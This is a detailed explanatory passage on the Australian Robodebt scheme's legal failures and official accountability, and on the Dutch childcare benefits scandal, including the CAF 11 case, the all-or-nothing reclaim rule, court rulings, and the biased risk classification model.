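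Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. An article Carney published about it in April 2018 strengthened her doubts, but her superiors refused her request for outside advice. By May another manager, Allyson Essex, was worried too. In July Essex asked for legal advice, which DSS's lawyers sought from the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm emailed a draft on 14 August, and DSS paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

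In September Essex agreed that the minister should receive a submission about the advice, but nobody sent one. Lumley gave Essex a folder containing all the legal advice on Robodebt, with a chronology, and raised the matter again in December, but she had no authority to take it to the minister herself. Two of Essex's senior colleagues said they had never heard of the Clayton Utz draft, and the Royal Commission believed them. Campbell had moved to DSS as its head the year before. The Royal Commission suggested that Essex had realised how awkward the advice would be for Campbell and had "dithered" until leaving the department herself.

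### The court cases of 2019

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a former welfare recipient, asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. DHS recalculated it five days later. On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, advised in draft that she had good prospects of success, and recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. The Royal Commission concluded that DHS was trying to avoid a ruling and to avoid revealing its position.

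Meanwhile, Manthorpe, the new ombudsman, had drafted a follow-up report that included a section on legality. On 8 March Leon wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and argued that his comments might influence the court. Five days later he agreed to remove the section, and his office again gave up a question that it had the power to pursue. The Government Solicitor's advice contradicted Leon later that month, but she did not correct what she had told Manthorpe when he sent her the final text on 29 March. The Royal Commission found that she had misled him.

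DHS took five months to send its questions to the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. During that time a second recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a similar case. On 24 September 2019, about a month after receiving the questions, the Solicitor-General replied that averaging as DHS used it did not comply with the law. DHS had first raised this question internally in January 2017.

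Leon waited five weeks before she told the minister, Stuart Robert, and DSS did not receive the opinion until 7 November. The Royal Commission found no bad faith in this delay, but thought it might reflect a culture in both departments that discouraged bad news. On 11 October another lawyer had advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim and should make every effort to resolve it. Robert instructed DHS on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and a class action began the same day. The Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

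Unlike earlier critics, the judges could give a public ruling on the law that would affect every averaged debt. The threat of such a ruling forced DHS to get a proper legal opinion. But the court could act only when somebody sued, and Masterton filed her case more than three and a half years after the first averaged debts. Even then, the government tried to keep the judges from ruling on the central question.

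### Who was responsible

The Royal Commission blamed the politicians' pursuit of savings and the officials who were too eager to oblige them. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter is now public. The Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It published its findings in March 2026.

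| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Deliberately misled Cabinet about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officials |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Knowingly misled the ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the ombudsman, or tried to |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Knowingly misled the ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
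| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of DHS | Knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet; stopped the legal advice of January 2017; suppressed a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

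The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that on 27 February 2015 Withnell told two DSS officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew that it would. The Commission was not satisfied that he also meant to mislead Cabinet, because by then he might have come to share two DHS colleagues' sincere but mistaken belief that the plan needed no new law.

It also found that by 25 March both DSS officials knew averaging was still in the plan and had come to agree with DHS. The Royal Commission had found no basis for concluding that one of them, Mr McBride, knew averaging was still in the plan. If the later finding is right, Withnell's deception does not fully explain why DSS's objection disappeared, because officials who had raised it no longer held that view.

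The two inquiries also disagreed about the consultants' report. DHS had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in early 2017 to help fix the scheme. It paid the firm in full but never took delivery of the report, which was critical and nearly finished. The Royal Commission held Campbell responsible for that decision. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that Golightly had made it without Campbell, because Golightly managed the contract and had already tried to influence the results.

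Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of this investigation. The Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that it would have referred both to prosecutors if it had had enough admissible evidence. But it had questioned them under a law that bars the use of their answers in criminal proceedings, and those answers included the most important admissions. It considered the remaining evidence insufficient to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

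In February 2015, Morrison signed an Executive Minute containing advice that the plan needed new legislation. Five weeks later, he took a proposal to Cabinet in which officials had written that it did not. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why the advice had changed. It relied on the Cabinet Handbook, under which ministers take "full responsibility for the content, quality, and accuracy" of what they submit. It found that by failing to ask, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

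The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether Morrison had been dishonest, and it accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency. Departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences later, and ministers treated the final proposal as a guarantee from both department heads that those differences had been settled. Morrison was not a lawyer, and other departments had also reviewed the proposal. The Department of Finance must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, and it raised no concerns.

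Both findings can stand because a minister answers to Cabinet for a department's mistakes even when not personally at fault, whereas corrupt conduct in this case required dishonesty or bad faith. The Anti-Corruption Commission drew this distinction itself. It cleared Morrison of dishonestly misleading Cabinet, but allowed that he may have been responsible to Cabinet for DSS's failings. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, went further and said that the Commission had cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

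The two bodies still disagree on some points. The Royal Commission thought an inquiry was obviously needed, while the Anti-Corruption Commission thought it reasonable for a minister to trust the final proposal. The Royal Commission also found untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Several witnesses told the Anti-Corruption Commission that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after searching for better evidence. Robodebt dropped that search. According to the Anti-Corruption Commission, Morrison relied on the Cabinet process as ministers normally did. That process could not protect anyone once the departments had agreed on the wrong answer.

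## The Dutch fraud investigations and the courts that upheld them

DHS tried to keep income averaging out of court because its lawyers doubted that it was legal, whereas Toeslagen deliberately sought court approval for its harshest rule, which let it reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small gap in a parent's records. From 2011 until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court almost always upheld the rule. Most of the evidence about how this happened comes from the 2020 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, in which a committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

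### The pressure to find fraud

Mark Rutte's first cabinet took office in October 2010, during a deep economic crisis, and planned large spending cuts. The coalition parties had agreed to fight benefit fraud harder and to recover every benefit paid in error. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, became responsible for Toeslagen. His briefing papers described childcare benefit as a problem area that was open to abuse and over budget. Weekers disliked the practice of paying first and checking later. His concern was reasonable, since people who have to repay large advances can end up in serious trouble.

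The fraud that did most to harden attitudes involved housing and healthcare benefits, not childcare. In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected these benefits using fake addresses. That June, Weekers visited Toeslagen's staff and told them that enough was enough. Rutte set up and chaired a committee of ministers on fraud. In late 2013 the ministers softened a draft letter to parliament, adding that mistakes were different from fraud and that officials should act proportionately. But they never discussed Toeslagen's methods, which were already much harsher than the approach in the letter. Rutte later conceded that the ministers' emphasis on fraud might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

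The Ministry of Finance also gave Toeslagen a financial reason to be strict. Under a "business case" drawn up in 2013, Toeslagen received €25 million a year for extra checks, of which €16.5 million came from the childcare budget. It had to earn the money back every year by reducing incorrect awards, so both correcting honest mistakes and stopping fraud could help meet the target. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of Toeslagen, said that the returns came from regular checks and that "fraud business case" had been a poor name.

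The target also drew staff away from correcting errors. When Blankestijn's successor, Agaath Cleyndert, started in December 2018, she had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks to complete the business case. In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a second, wider House of Representatives inquiry concluded that such arrangements encouraged agencies to look for more fraud even where there was none.

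### CAF 11

The CAF's official targets were "facilitators", people who organised fraud or made it possible for others. Tax staff and outside bodies reported suspicions to the team, which investigated and made recommendations. The team could not stop benefits itself, so Toeslagen did that, often for every client of the suspected agency.

People, not the risk classification model, chose these groups. A parent became part of a CAF case by using an agency that somebody had reported. Some information did pass from the investigators to risk selection, because senior tax officials decided in February 2014 to add the CAF's files to the sources used for risk selection.

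CAF 11, code-named Hawaï, began with two 2011 reports by a municipal health service about a childminding agency called Dadim. The CAF made sixteen visits to childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, Toeslagen's enforcement managers decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents who used the agency. One of those managers, who also worked for the CAF, issued the order without giving adequate reasons. Investigators did not visit Dadim itself until late May. They then discussed the case with the tax authority's criminal investigators and the public prosecutors. The conclusion was that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but Toeslagen went ahead anyway.

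Under a procedure called a "soft stop", Toeslagen announced that payments would end on a future date unless the parents proved before then that they were entitled to them. Parents had to send in many documents. Toeslagen sent no reminders, and according to an internal summary from 2019, staff had orders to examine the papers very critically: "We had to find something". In almost every case it confirmed the stop and reclaimed all the benefit it had paid for 2012, 2013 and 2014. From September 2014 the parents could not apply again.

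Toeslagen did not tell the parents which documents were missing or wrong, so those who objected had to guess what to argue. Many waited more than two years for an answer. Officials read each family's papers, but this was not human review, because they were looking for grounds to confirm a decision their managers had already made about the whole group.

Ms González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, asked the national ombudsman for help. He twice sent her back to the tax authority's complaints department before opening an investigation in November 2016. Meanwhile, one parent's case had reached the Council of State. Toeslagen had stopped her advances from September 2014, and she had not paid for all her childcare in the remaining months. Toeslagen argued that she had therefore lost her right to benefit for the whole year, including the eight months she had paid for. On 8 March 2017 the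 judges rejected this argument and ruled that Toeslagen had stopped her payments unlawfully.

Five days later Ms Palmen, an internal legal adviser at Toeslagen, sent its managers a memo on CAF 11. She wrote that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly, and asked how it could have stopped 300 people's benefits without a valid reason and ignored their objections for two years. She recommended compensation. The managers discussed only how to proceed, and decided to keep examining each family separately. When González Pérez met officials that spring to discuss a solution, they asked her for more documents.

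### The 80/20 presumption

In February 2014, Hans Blokpoel, a senior manager at the tax authority, told colleagues that about 80 per cent of the clients in a CAF case were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". He later told the inquiry that the figures were assumptions, meant as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach. Around the same time, senior officials lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. They also agreed to tell politicians about the 80/20 problem. That item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no proof that anyone had acted on it.

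Even if Blokpoel's guess was right, Toeslagen stopped the benefits of about 60 innocent parents in CAF 11 alone. Veld's defence was that people must be able to get wrong decisions corrected. That might justify briefly stopping a group's benefits if officials check the group quickly and fairly. But in CAF 11, parents who had done nothing wrong could wait years without learning what they had to prove.

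Some evidence seems to support the guess. In a case known as CAF 16, officials reported that many parents had turned out to be committing fraud. In the case of De Parel, another childcare organisation, they calculated that 87 per cent of the parents had no entitlement after Toeslagen had considered their objections. That figure does not measure fraud, because under the all-or-nothing rule a parent with a small unpaid bill had no more entitlement than one who had invented the childcare. With a rule this strict, officials could expect to find that most of any group they suspected was "wrong".

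In 2014 the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment began its own project using the same approach. It aimed to close bad childminding agencies, partly by reclaiming benefit from their clients so that the agencies would run out of money. Officials knew at the start that 80 per cent of the agencies had no timesheets, so they could count on finding mistakes. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, approved the project. He told the inquiry that he had not realised it used parents' debts against the agencies, although this was explicit in the project plans.

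### How a small gap cost a whole year's benefit

Michiel Scheltema, the government's former commissioner for administrative law, explained the all-or-nothing rule with slightly simplified figures from a real case. A parent receives €10,000 in benefit and has to contribute €1,300 towards childcare that costs €11,300. The full benefit goes to the childcare centre. At a later check, the parent can account for only €1,000 of the contribution, leaving €300 missing.

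Under the all-or-nothing rule, Toeslagen set the benefit at zero and reclaimed €10,000. If it had instead calculated the benefit from the €11,000 the parent could prove they had paid, the benefit at the same subsidy rate would have been about €9,735 and the debt about €265. The rule made the debt almost 38 times as large, and the parent had already paid the money to the childcare centre. Parents with the lowest incomes received the most benefit, so they also faced the largest reclaims.

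As late as 2018, the Council of State upheld the loss of a year's benefit because a parent had not paid €190 out of €17,062. Parents could also lose the whole benefit over a missing signature, or a contract that did not state the hourly rate. Paying the missing sum years later did not help, because the judges required payment during the period of care or shortly afterwards. Yet in December 2012 the same court said that parents kept their benefit if they paid the contribution and the childminder returned it under a written gift agreement. A family that also got free childcare, but without the right paperwork, would have had to repay a year's benefit.

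No law prescribed this rule. In 2009 Toeslagen was investigating agencies that offered "free" childcare, and it asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, what to do about parents who had paid no contribution. He advised reducing their benefit after looking at each case, but said a case could be made for setting it at zero. Toeslagen chose zero because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. It did not ask ministers, and it later applied the rule to administrative errors as well.

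Toeslagen gave its best argument for the rule in court in 2019. It argued that if parents who overstated their costs had to repay only the excess, those who were caught would end up no worse off than if they had claimed honestly, so parents could gamble on not being checked. This is a real problem, but a fine for deliberate overstatement would address it without ruining people who made mistakes. The government had raised the maximum fine to 100 per cent of the defrauded sum in its 2012 tax plan.

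### "Malice or gross negligence"

People who owed money to Toeslagen could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority based the instalments on what they could afford and stopped asking for payments after two years, although it could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years. It refused a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from malice or gross negligence. The person then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, whatever their income. The parent in Scheltema's example would have owed about €417 a month. One family whose case reached the Council of State in 2019 had to repay €34,566, which comes to €1,440 a month over 24 months.

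A parent who missed these payments could lose their car or home, and other organisations might refuse them debt counselling. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans on this ground, often without a second person checking the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

The tax authority also used the size of a debt to decide whether to look for malice. It examined debts above €1,500 until mid-2016, then raised the threshold to €10,000 to save work. A February 2016 memo proposed automatically labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit as malicious, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. There were later indications that the tax authority had done something similar for a time. This would have meant judging parents' state of mind by the size of their debt alone. The all-or-nothing rule made this worse, because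 a missing €300 could become a debt of €10,000, large enough for officials to suspect malice.

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. In a random sample, the government could not justify 94 per cent of the decisions by the standards of 2020. The sample shows that officials routinely made a very damaging accusation without being able to support it. The 94 per cent includes cases in which they had failed to record a proper reason or to explain it to the parent, so it does not show how many people were innocent.

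### Two ministries and no decision

The Ministry of Finance ran Toeslagen, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for childcare policy and its budget. Two successive state secretaries for finance questioned the all-or-nothing rule, but the ministries did not decide to replace it until 9 October 2019, two weeks before the Council of State ended it.

In October 2012, officials warned Weekers that parents who had used De Appelbloesem, an agency suspected of fraud, faced debts comparable to a year's salary. He preferred to ask them only for their unpaid contributions, and on 17 December his officials drew up a plan for this, which he approved. Two days later, the Council of State upheld a full reclaim in a similar case. The officials then told him that a full reclaim was the only legal option, and he gave way.

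His successor, Eric Wiebes, received a memo about De Parel in November 2014 and wondered in the margin why parents had to repay everything. The tax authority proposed basing the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid. Wiebes agreed to call Asscher if Asscher's ministry refused. In January 2015, the ministry's childcare director told tax officials that it would not propose changing the law. Nobody told Wiebes, so he never called Asscher, whose own officials did not put the proposal to him. Six months later, those officials wrote to Asscher that Wiebes no longer considered the matter a priority. Veld, who was still running the tax authority at the time, could not explain where they had got this idea.

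Asscher had also received letters from parents who had to repay between €8,000 and more than €30,000. He replied sympathetically that he could not intervene in individual cases. He was working on a plan to replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers. This would have prevented many future debts but would not have helped people already in debt. His ministry worked on the plan for more than three years, until Tamara van Ark cancelled it in April 2018. The official who had led the work since 2016 learned of the all-or-nothing rule only in early 2018.

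### Parliament

Parliament had helped create the problem. When it debated the general benefits law in 2005, members proposed a hardship clause but never put it to a vote. They saw the consequences fairly early, and in 2010 they passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The government replied that parents were responsible for their own applications and could sue the agency, but De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Members later rejected a motion to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from the parents at De Parel.

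They were also working with poor information. In September 2017 Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who pursued the affair for years, asked whether the sudden stop in 2014 had caused families unnecessary harm. Wiebes answered that there was no evidence of this, although the ombudsman had described the harm in detail five weeks before. He later told the inquiry that his answer had been "idiotic". Officials had not shown him Palmen's memo. A summary prepared for his successor, Menno Snel, in June 2019 mentioned the memo, but the next version, two days later, did not. Parliament received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages, and received those passages only after the committee had read them out at a public hearing.

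The government also refused on principle to release internal documents. Rutte argued that officials and ministers could not think freely if their discussions became public before they reached a decision. Governments do need some such confidentiality, but the House of Representatives of the States General found that ministries regularly applied it too broadly. In this case, the government withheld from parliament a legal adviser's conclusion that the state had wronged several hundred families.

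### The Council of State

Parents could make a final appeal to the Council of State. Dutch administrative law generally bars decisions that harm a person out of proportion to their purpose, but not where a statute leaves the authority no choice. In a June 2016 ruling, the judges explained why they considered childcare benefit such a case. They read the childcare law as giving no right to benefit unless the parent had paid all the costs. Under the general benefits law, a person whose benefit was revised downwards owed the entire amount reclaimed. On this reading, neither Toeslagen nor the courts could weigh whether reclaiming the full amount was disproportionate.

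On 23 October 2019 the same court interpreted the same provisions differently, although Parliament had not changed the law. It held that a parent who had paid part of the childcare costs could be entitled to part of the benefit, because the childcare law makes the amount of benefit depend on the costs. It also held that the general benefits law requires parents to pay what Toeslagen reclaims but does not require Toeslagen to reclaim everything, so Toeslagen had a choice and had to use it proportionately. The judges said they had changed their minds because so many cases had shown how serious the financial consequences were, and they cited the ombudsman's 2017 report and two studies by a government advisory council.

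Bert Marseille, the law professor who gave evidence to the inquiry, welcomed the result but criticized the explanation. He found the old reading of the general benefits law understandable because its wording is strict. But he thought the old reading of the childcare law had been wrong and the judges should have admitted it. He accused them of choosing to be helpless. The Council of State's advisory department had recommended a hardship clause in 2004, which the cabinet rejected, so the Council had foreseen the danger of a law without exceptions.

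The judges were not solely to blame. Marseille was convinced that they would have accepted a milder policy if Toeslagen had adopted one. Sjoerd Zijlstra, another law professor, analysed the rulings for the committee and thought this possible but unlikely. Toeslagen never tried, so nobody can know. Since 2013 its officials had been telling ministers that the judges required the strict policy, but at the hearing that led to the 2016 ruling it told the judges that the law left it no choice. Few legal scholars objected either, and Zijlstra found only two authors who had criticised the rulings in print before October 2019. One was Scheltema, who first presented his example in a lecture on 5 April 2019, with several of the judges in the audience. Later that month the court made its first real exception, in a case where a parent had failed to pay €115.44 out of €11,891.

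### From the ombudsman's report to the cabinet's resignation

The ombudsman published his report on CAF 11 on 9 August 2017. He found that Toeslagen had treated 232 families unfairly, and recommended that it apologise, pay them compensation and reconsider the objections it had rejected. Officials assured ministers that Toeslagen had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016 and that this could not happen again. Snel, who took over in October, accepted most of the recommendations, but offered apologies only to parents whom Toeslagen now found to be entitled. He offered no compensation to the group, so parents had to apply for damages individually. In 2018 he added a payment of €500 for each half-year beyond two years that an objection had been pending. He did not ask whether there were other cases like CAF 11.

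The official view changed when journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the finance ministry, in May 2019, what evidence of fraud there had been. Officials had to reconstruct the case to answer them. By 4 June, more than five years after the decision to stop the parents' benefits, they had concluded that the parents had been right. Snel wanted to compensate them, but government lawyers warned that other groups might then claim too, and he decided to wait for a committee he had just set up under Piet Hein Donner.

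The tax authority continued to collect debts in the other CAF cases. By August it knew of 8,405 parents in those cases, of whom 4,527 still owed money. Officials advised Snel not to suspend collection, partly because people might take a suspension as an admission that these cases had gone wrong too. He followed their advice until 4 November, when members of parliament pressed him to stop collecting.

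Ten days later the Donner committee reported that CAF 11 had involved "institutional bias". It meant that Toeslagen had assumed from the start that the parents were fraudsters, only because they belonged to the group under investigation, and had carried this assumption into its checks, its handling of objections, its debt collection and its treatment of new applications. This explains why the usual remedies failed, since an objection went to another official who began with the same suspicion instead of looking at the evidence afresh. Snel resigned on 18 December. By Christmas almost all the CAF 11 parents had received compensation, but the much larger operation for other victims had yet to start.

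The parliamentary committee held its hearings in November 2020 and reported on 17 December. It listed ten occasions since 2005 when ministers or senior officials could have prevented or reduced the harm, starting with the missing hardship clause. Under its narrow remit, it had to concentrate on ministers and top officials, and it left the use of nationality in risk selection to the data protection authority. Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021.

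Parliament then ordered the wider inquiry into fraud policy, which reported on 26 February 2024. The committee examined social security, Toeslagen's benefits and parliament's own conduct. According to the House of Representatives, members had passed poor laws and failed to repair them, and together with journalists they had driven the demand for toughness. The committee held the cabinet, parliament and the courts jointly responsible and warned that the causes remained. It recommended abolishing the benefits system, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and moving the administrative judges from the Council of State to the ordinary judiciary.

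## The Dutch risk classification model

The parents in CAF 11 came under suspicion through their childminding agency, whereas Toeslagen's risk classification model scored individual applications every month. In October 2021, Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* accused the tax authority of discrimination, and the next day a member of parliament asked the government to disclose the system. A month later, the finance ministry sent parliament the first detailed written account of the model, along with more than seventy internal documents, but could not promise that the set was complete (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

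### How the model scored an application

Toeslagen staff built the model in 2013 for rent benefit and childcare benefit, and used it from April 2013 to November 2019. Its stated purpose was to catch mistakes before they led to large debts. The model therefore covered new applications and requested changes, such as extra hours of childcare, while the award was still provisional. But in 2013 the government also presented it as a measure against organised fraud. A parliamentary inquiry objected in 2024 that this confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud, and Toeslagen quotes the objection in its follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

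Staff gave the software a list of indicators (facts about an application that might point to a mistake) and thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The software gave most weight to values common among the incorrect applications and rare among the correct ones. It also set its own cut-off points, which might be 10 kilometres between home and childcare if mistakes were more frequent beyond that distance. Paying only a small personal contribution often raised the score substantially. Other childcare indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Some values lowered the score because they were typical of correct applications.

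Training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to each value of each indicator. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's report of July 2020, draws on eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019. An application's points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. From time to time Toeslagen retrained the model on newer examples, which changed the weights and removed indicators that no longer helped to predict mistakes.

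Toeslagen told the Data Protection Authority that in principle officials checked everything that scored above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. How many they checked also depended on how many officials were free, so the same score could lead to a check one month and not the next. Toeslagen stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. It abolished the model in July 2020 for failing to meet data protection law. Managers did not approve the required assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021.

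### What the officials knew

Selection affected people even before an official had looked at their case. New applicants received nothing until the check was finished, which sometimes took several months. The ministry acknowledged that this could cause financial difficulties. People who already received the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

Officials did not know why the model had selected an application or what score the application had received. Toeslagen's system only marked it as "high risk".

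Hiding the score from officials has some merit, since they cannot defer to a number they have not seen, but hiding the reason for the selection is harder to justify. An official who knows only that a case is risky has to look for a problem, instead of asking about a specific oddity such as the distance to the childcare centre. In 2021 Toeslagen tested a different design on 500 rent benefit applications. Officials knew why each application had been selected and told the applicant.

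The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established, however, that officials could see an applicant's nationality in the benefits system while they worked. Toeslagen later sampled 2,400 case files and found no reference to nationality, which suggests that officials did not usually record it as a reason for their actions.

Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule to childcare benefit until late 2019, regardless of what had prompted the check. The ministry also admitted that Toeslagen sometimes lost the evidence people sent in and then wrongly cut their benefit.

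### How past checks can distort a model

Officials find mistakes only in the applications they check, so a model trained on their findings may reproduce their earlier choices about whom to check. If two groups of applicants make mistakes equally often but officials check one group four times as much, they will find about four times as many mistakes in that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
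| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with a mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications checked, chosen at random | 2,000 | 500 |
| Mistakes found | 200 | 50 |
| Mistakes found, as a share of all applications | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistakes found, as a share of checked applications | 10% | 10% |

If every unchecked application counts as correct in the training data, group A appears four times as risky as group B. An office that checks only the highest scores might then use all 2,500 of its checks on group A. It would find about 250 mistakes there and none in group B, and the next version of the model would rate group A as even riskier.

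A model trained only on checked applications avoids this error, because the rate in the last row is the same for both groups. The ministry's description suggests that the Dutch model was trained this way. But such a model is still unreliable if officials chose which applications to check differently in the two groups. Suppose they picked the 2,000 from group A by following up tips, and a quarter of those contained mistakes. The error rate in the training data would be 25 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, although each group as a whole had 1,000 mistakes. Unless the model had an indicator for the tips, it would attribute the difference to whatever else distinguished group A, such as nationality or income.

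Toeslagen first trained the model mainly on applications that officials had already chosen to examine, and later added ones that the model had selected. Toeslagen also added randomly chosen applications, which is the right remedy for this selection bias, but the ministry did not state how many. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry criticised the lack of any statistical correction for bias.

The model initially treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, but this indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners. This change is consistent with a distorted start. The ministry suggested another possible reason: clearer information in several languages had helped people apply correctly. Both explanations could be true, and the surviving records are not enough to tell.

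The labels were also questionable. If Toeslagen lost someone's documents and cut the benefit, the case presumably became an example of an incorrect application. The same could happen to someone who did not understand a letter. A model trained on such cases would partly predict who has trouble with official correspondence.

### The Data Protection Authority's findings

The Data Protection Authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The director of Toeslagen withdrew these assurances in April 2019. In its July 2020 report, which covers only childcare benefit, the regulator identified three separate violations.

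Until January 2014 the population register recorded any other nationality that a Dutch citizen held, and Toeslagen copied this into its own system. In January 2020 the system still contained such data on 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Toeslagen did not need the information, so keeping it was unlawful, but the Data Protection Authority did not class the storage as discriminatory. The risk model did not use the data, so somebody with Dutch and Turkish nationality scored the same on citizenship as somebody with only Dutch nationality.

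The model's own violation was its use of a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship. A "no" raised an application's score, but never enough on its own to get the application selected. Toeslagen had included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud case and partly because staff found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013 and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects.

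Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive benefits. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and treated a Swede who was entitled to benefits the same as somebody without a residence permit. The Data Protection Authority ruled that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive means, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it dated from 2013. Toeslagen kept using the indicator for rent benefit, which the investigation did not cover, until April 2019.

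The remaining violation concerned searches for organised fraud, which staff conducted separately from the model. In July 2013 an employee ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to detect sudden increases. When investigators followed up a tip about an agency, they also requested the nationalities of its clients. In two cases they asked for data on every applicant of a particular nationality. One employee proposed an overview of applications by "ethnicity", to see whether anything looked strange. The tax authority said the employee had meant nationality. Staff had deleted most of the results, so the Data Protection Authority could not establish how often they had run the monthly count or how they had used it. It ruled that using nationality in this way was also unlawful and discriminatory.

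On 25 November 2021, the Data Protection Authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for the three violations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It fined each of the two discriminatory violations more heavily than the storage of dual nationality, as the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained to parliament. The Authority also held the false answers of 2017 against Toeslagen. The minister had already admitted the violations and did not contest the fine.

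### Who the model selected

The government analysed the model's selections in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it sent to parliament in April 2022. From 2014 to 2019, officials carried out about 92,000 manual assessments of about 79,000 people. Some 66,000 of these assessments concerned rent benefit and only 26,000, or roughly 370 a month, concerned childcare benefit. About 20,000 of the people assessed did not have Dutch nationality, including some 4,000 applicants for childcare benefit.

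The table compares the people selected with everyone who received the same benefit. The data on characteristics cover 2015 to 2019 because Toeslagen could not recover earlier data.

| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all recipients | Rent: selected | Rent: all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income (applicant for childcare, household for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
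| With a partner | 23% | 86% | not given | not given |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

One indicator in the model was how long ago an applicant's citizen service number, which the Dutch government uses to identify people, had become active. According to an internal document, its purpose was to determine "how long someone has been in the Netherlands". A recent number often belongs to a recent immigrant, so this indicator can disadvantage foreigners even if a model has no information on their nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged the link with nationality and reported it to the Data Protection Authority. It had not drawn attention to the indicator in its earlier letters.

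These differences are large, but they do not measure how much of the selection was unfair. The ministry pointed out that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and can therefore face the largest reclaims. The model also selected from new applications and changes, but the analysis compared its selections with all recipients, many of whom had been receiving benefit for years. Recent immigrants are probably more common among new applicants, so even a random selection might have overrepresented them.

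The analysts also could not isolate the effect of any one indicator, because the weights had changed repeatedly and people with the highest scores usually scored high on several indicators at once. The ministry still accepted that bias might have affected the results. It also conceded that Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns, but that nobody had thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole until late 2019.

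### How much harm the model caused

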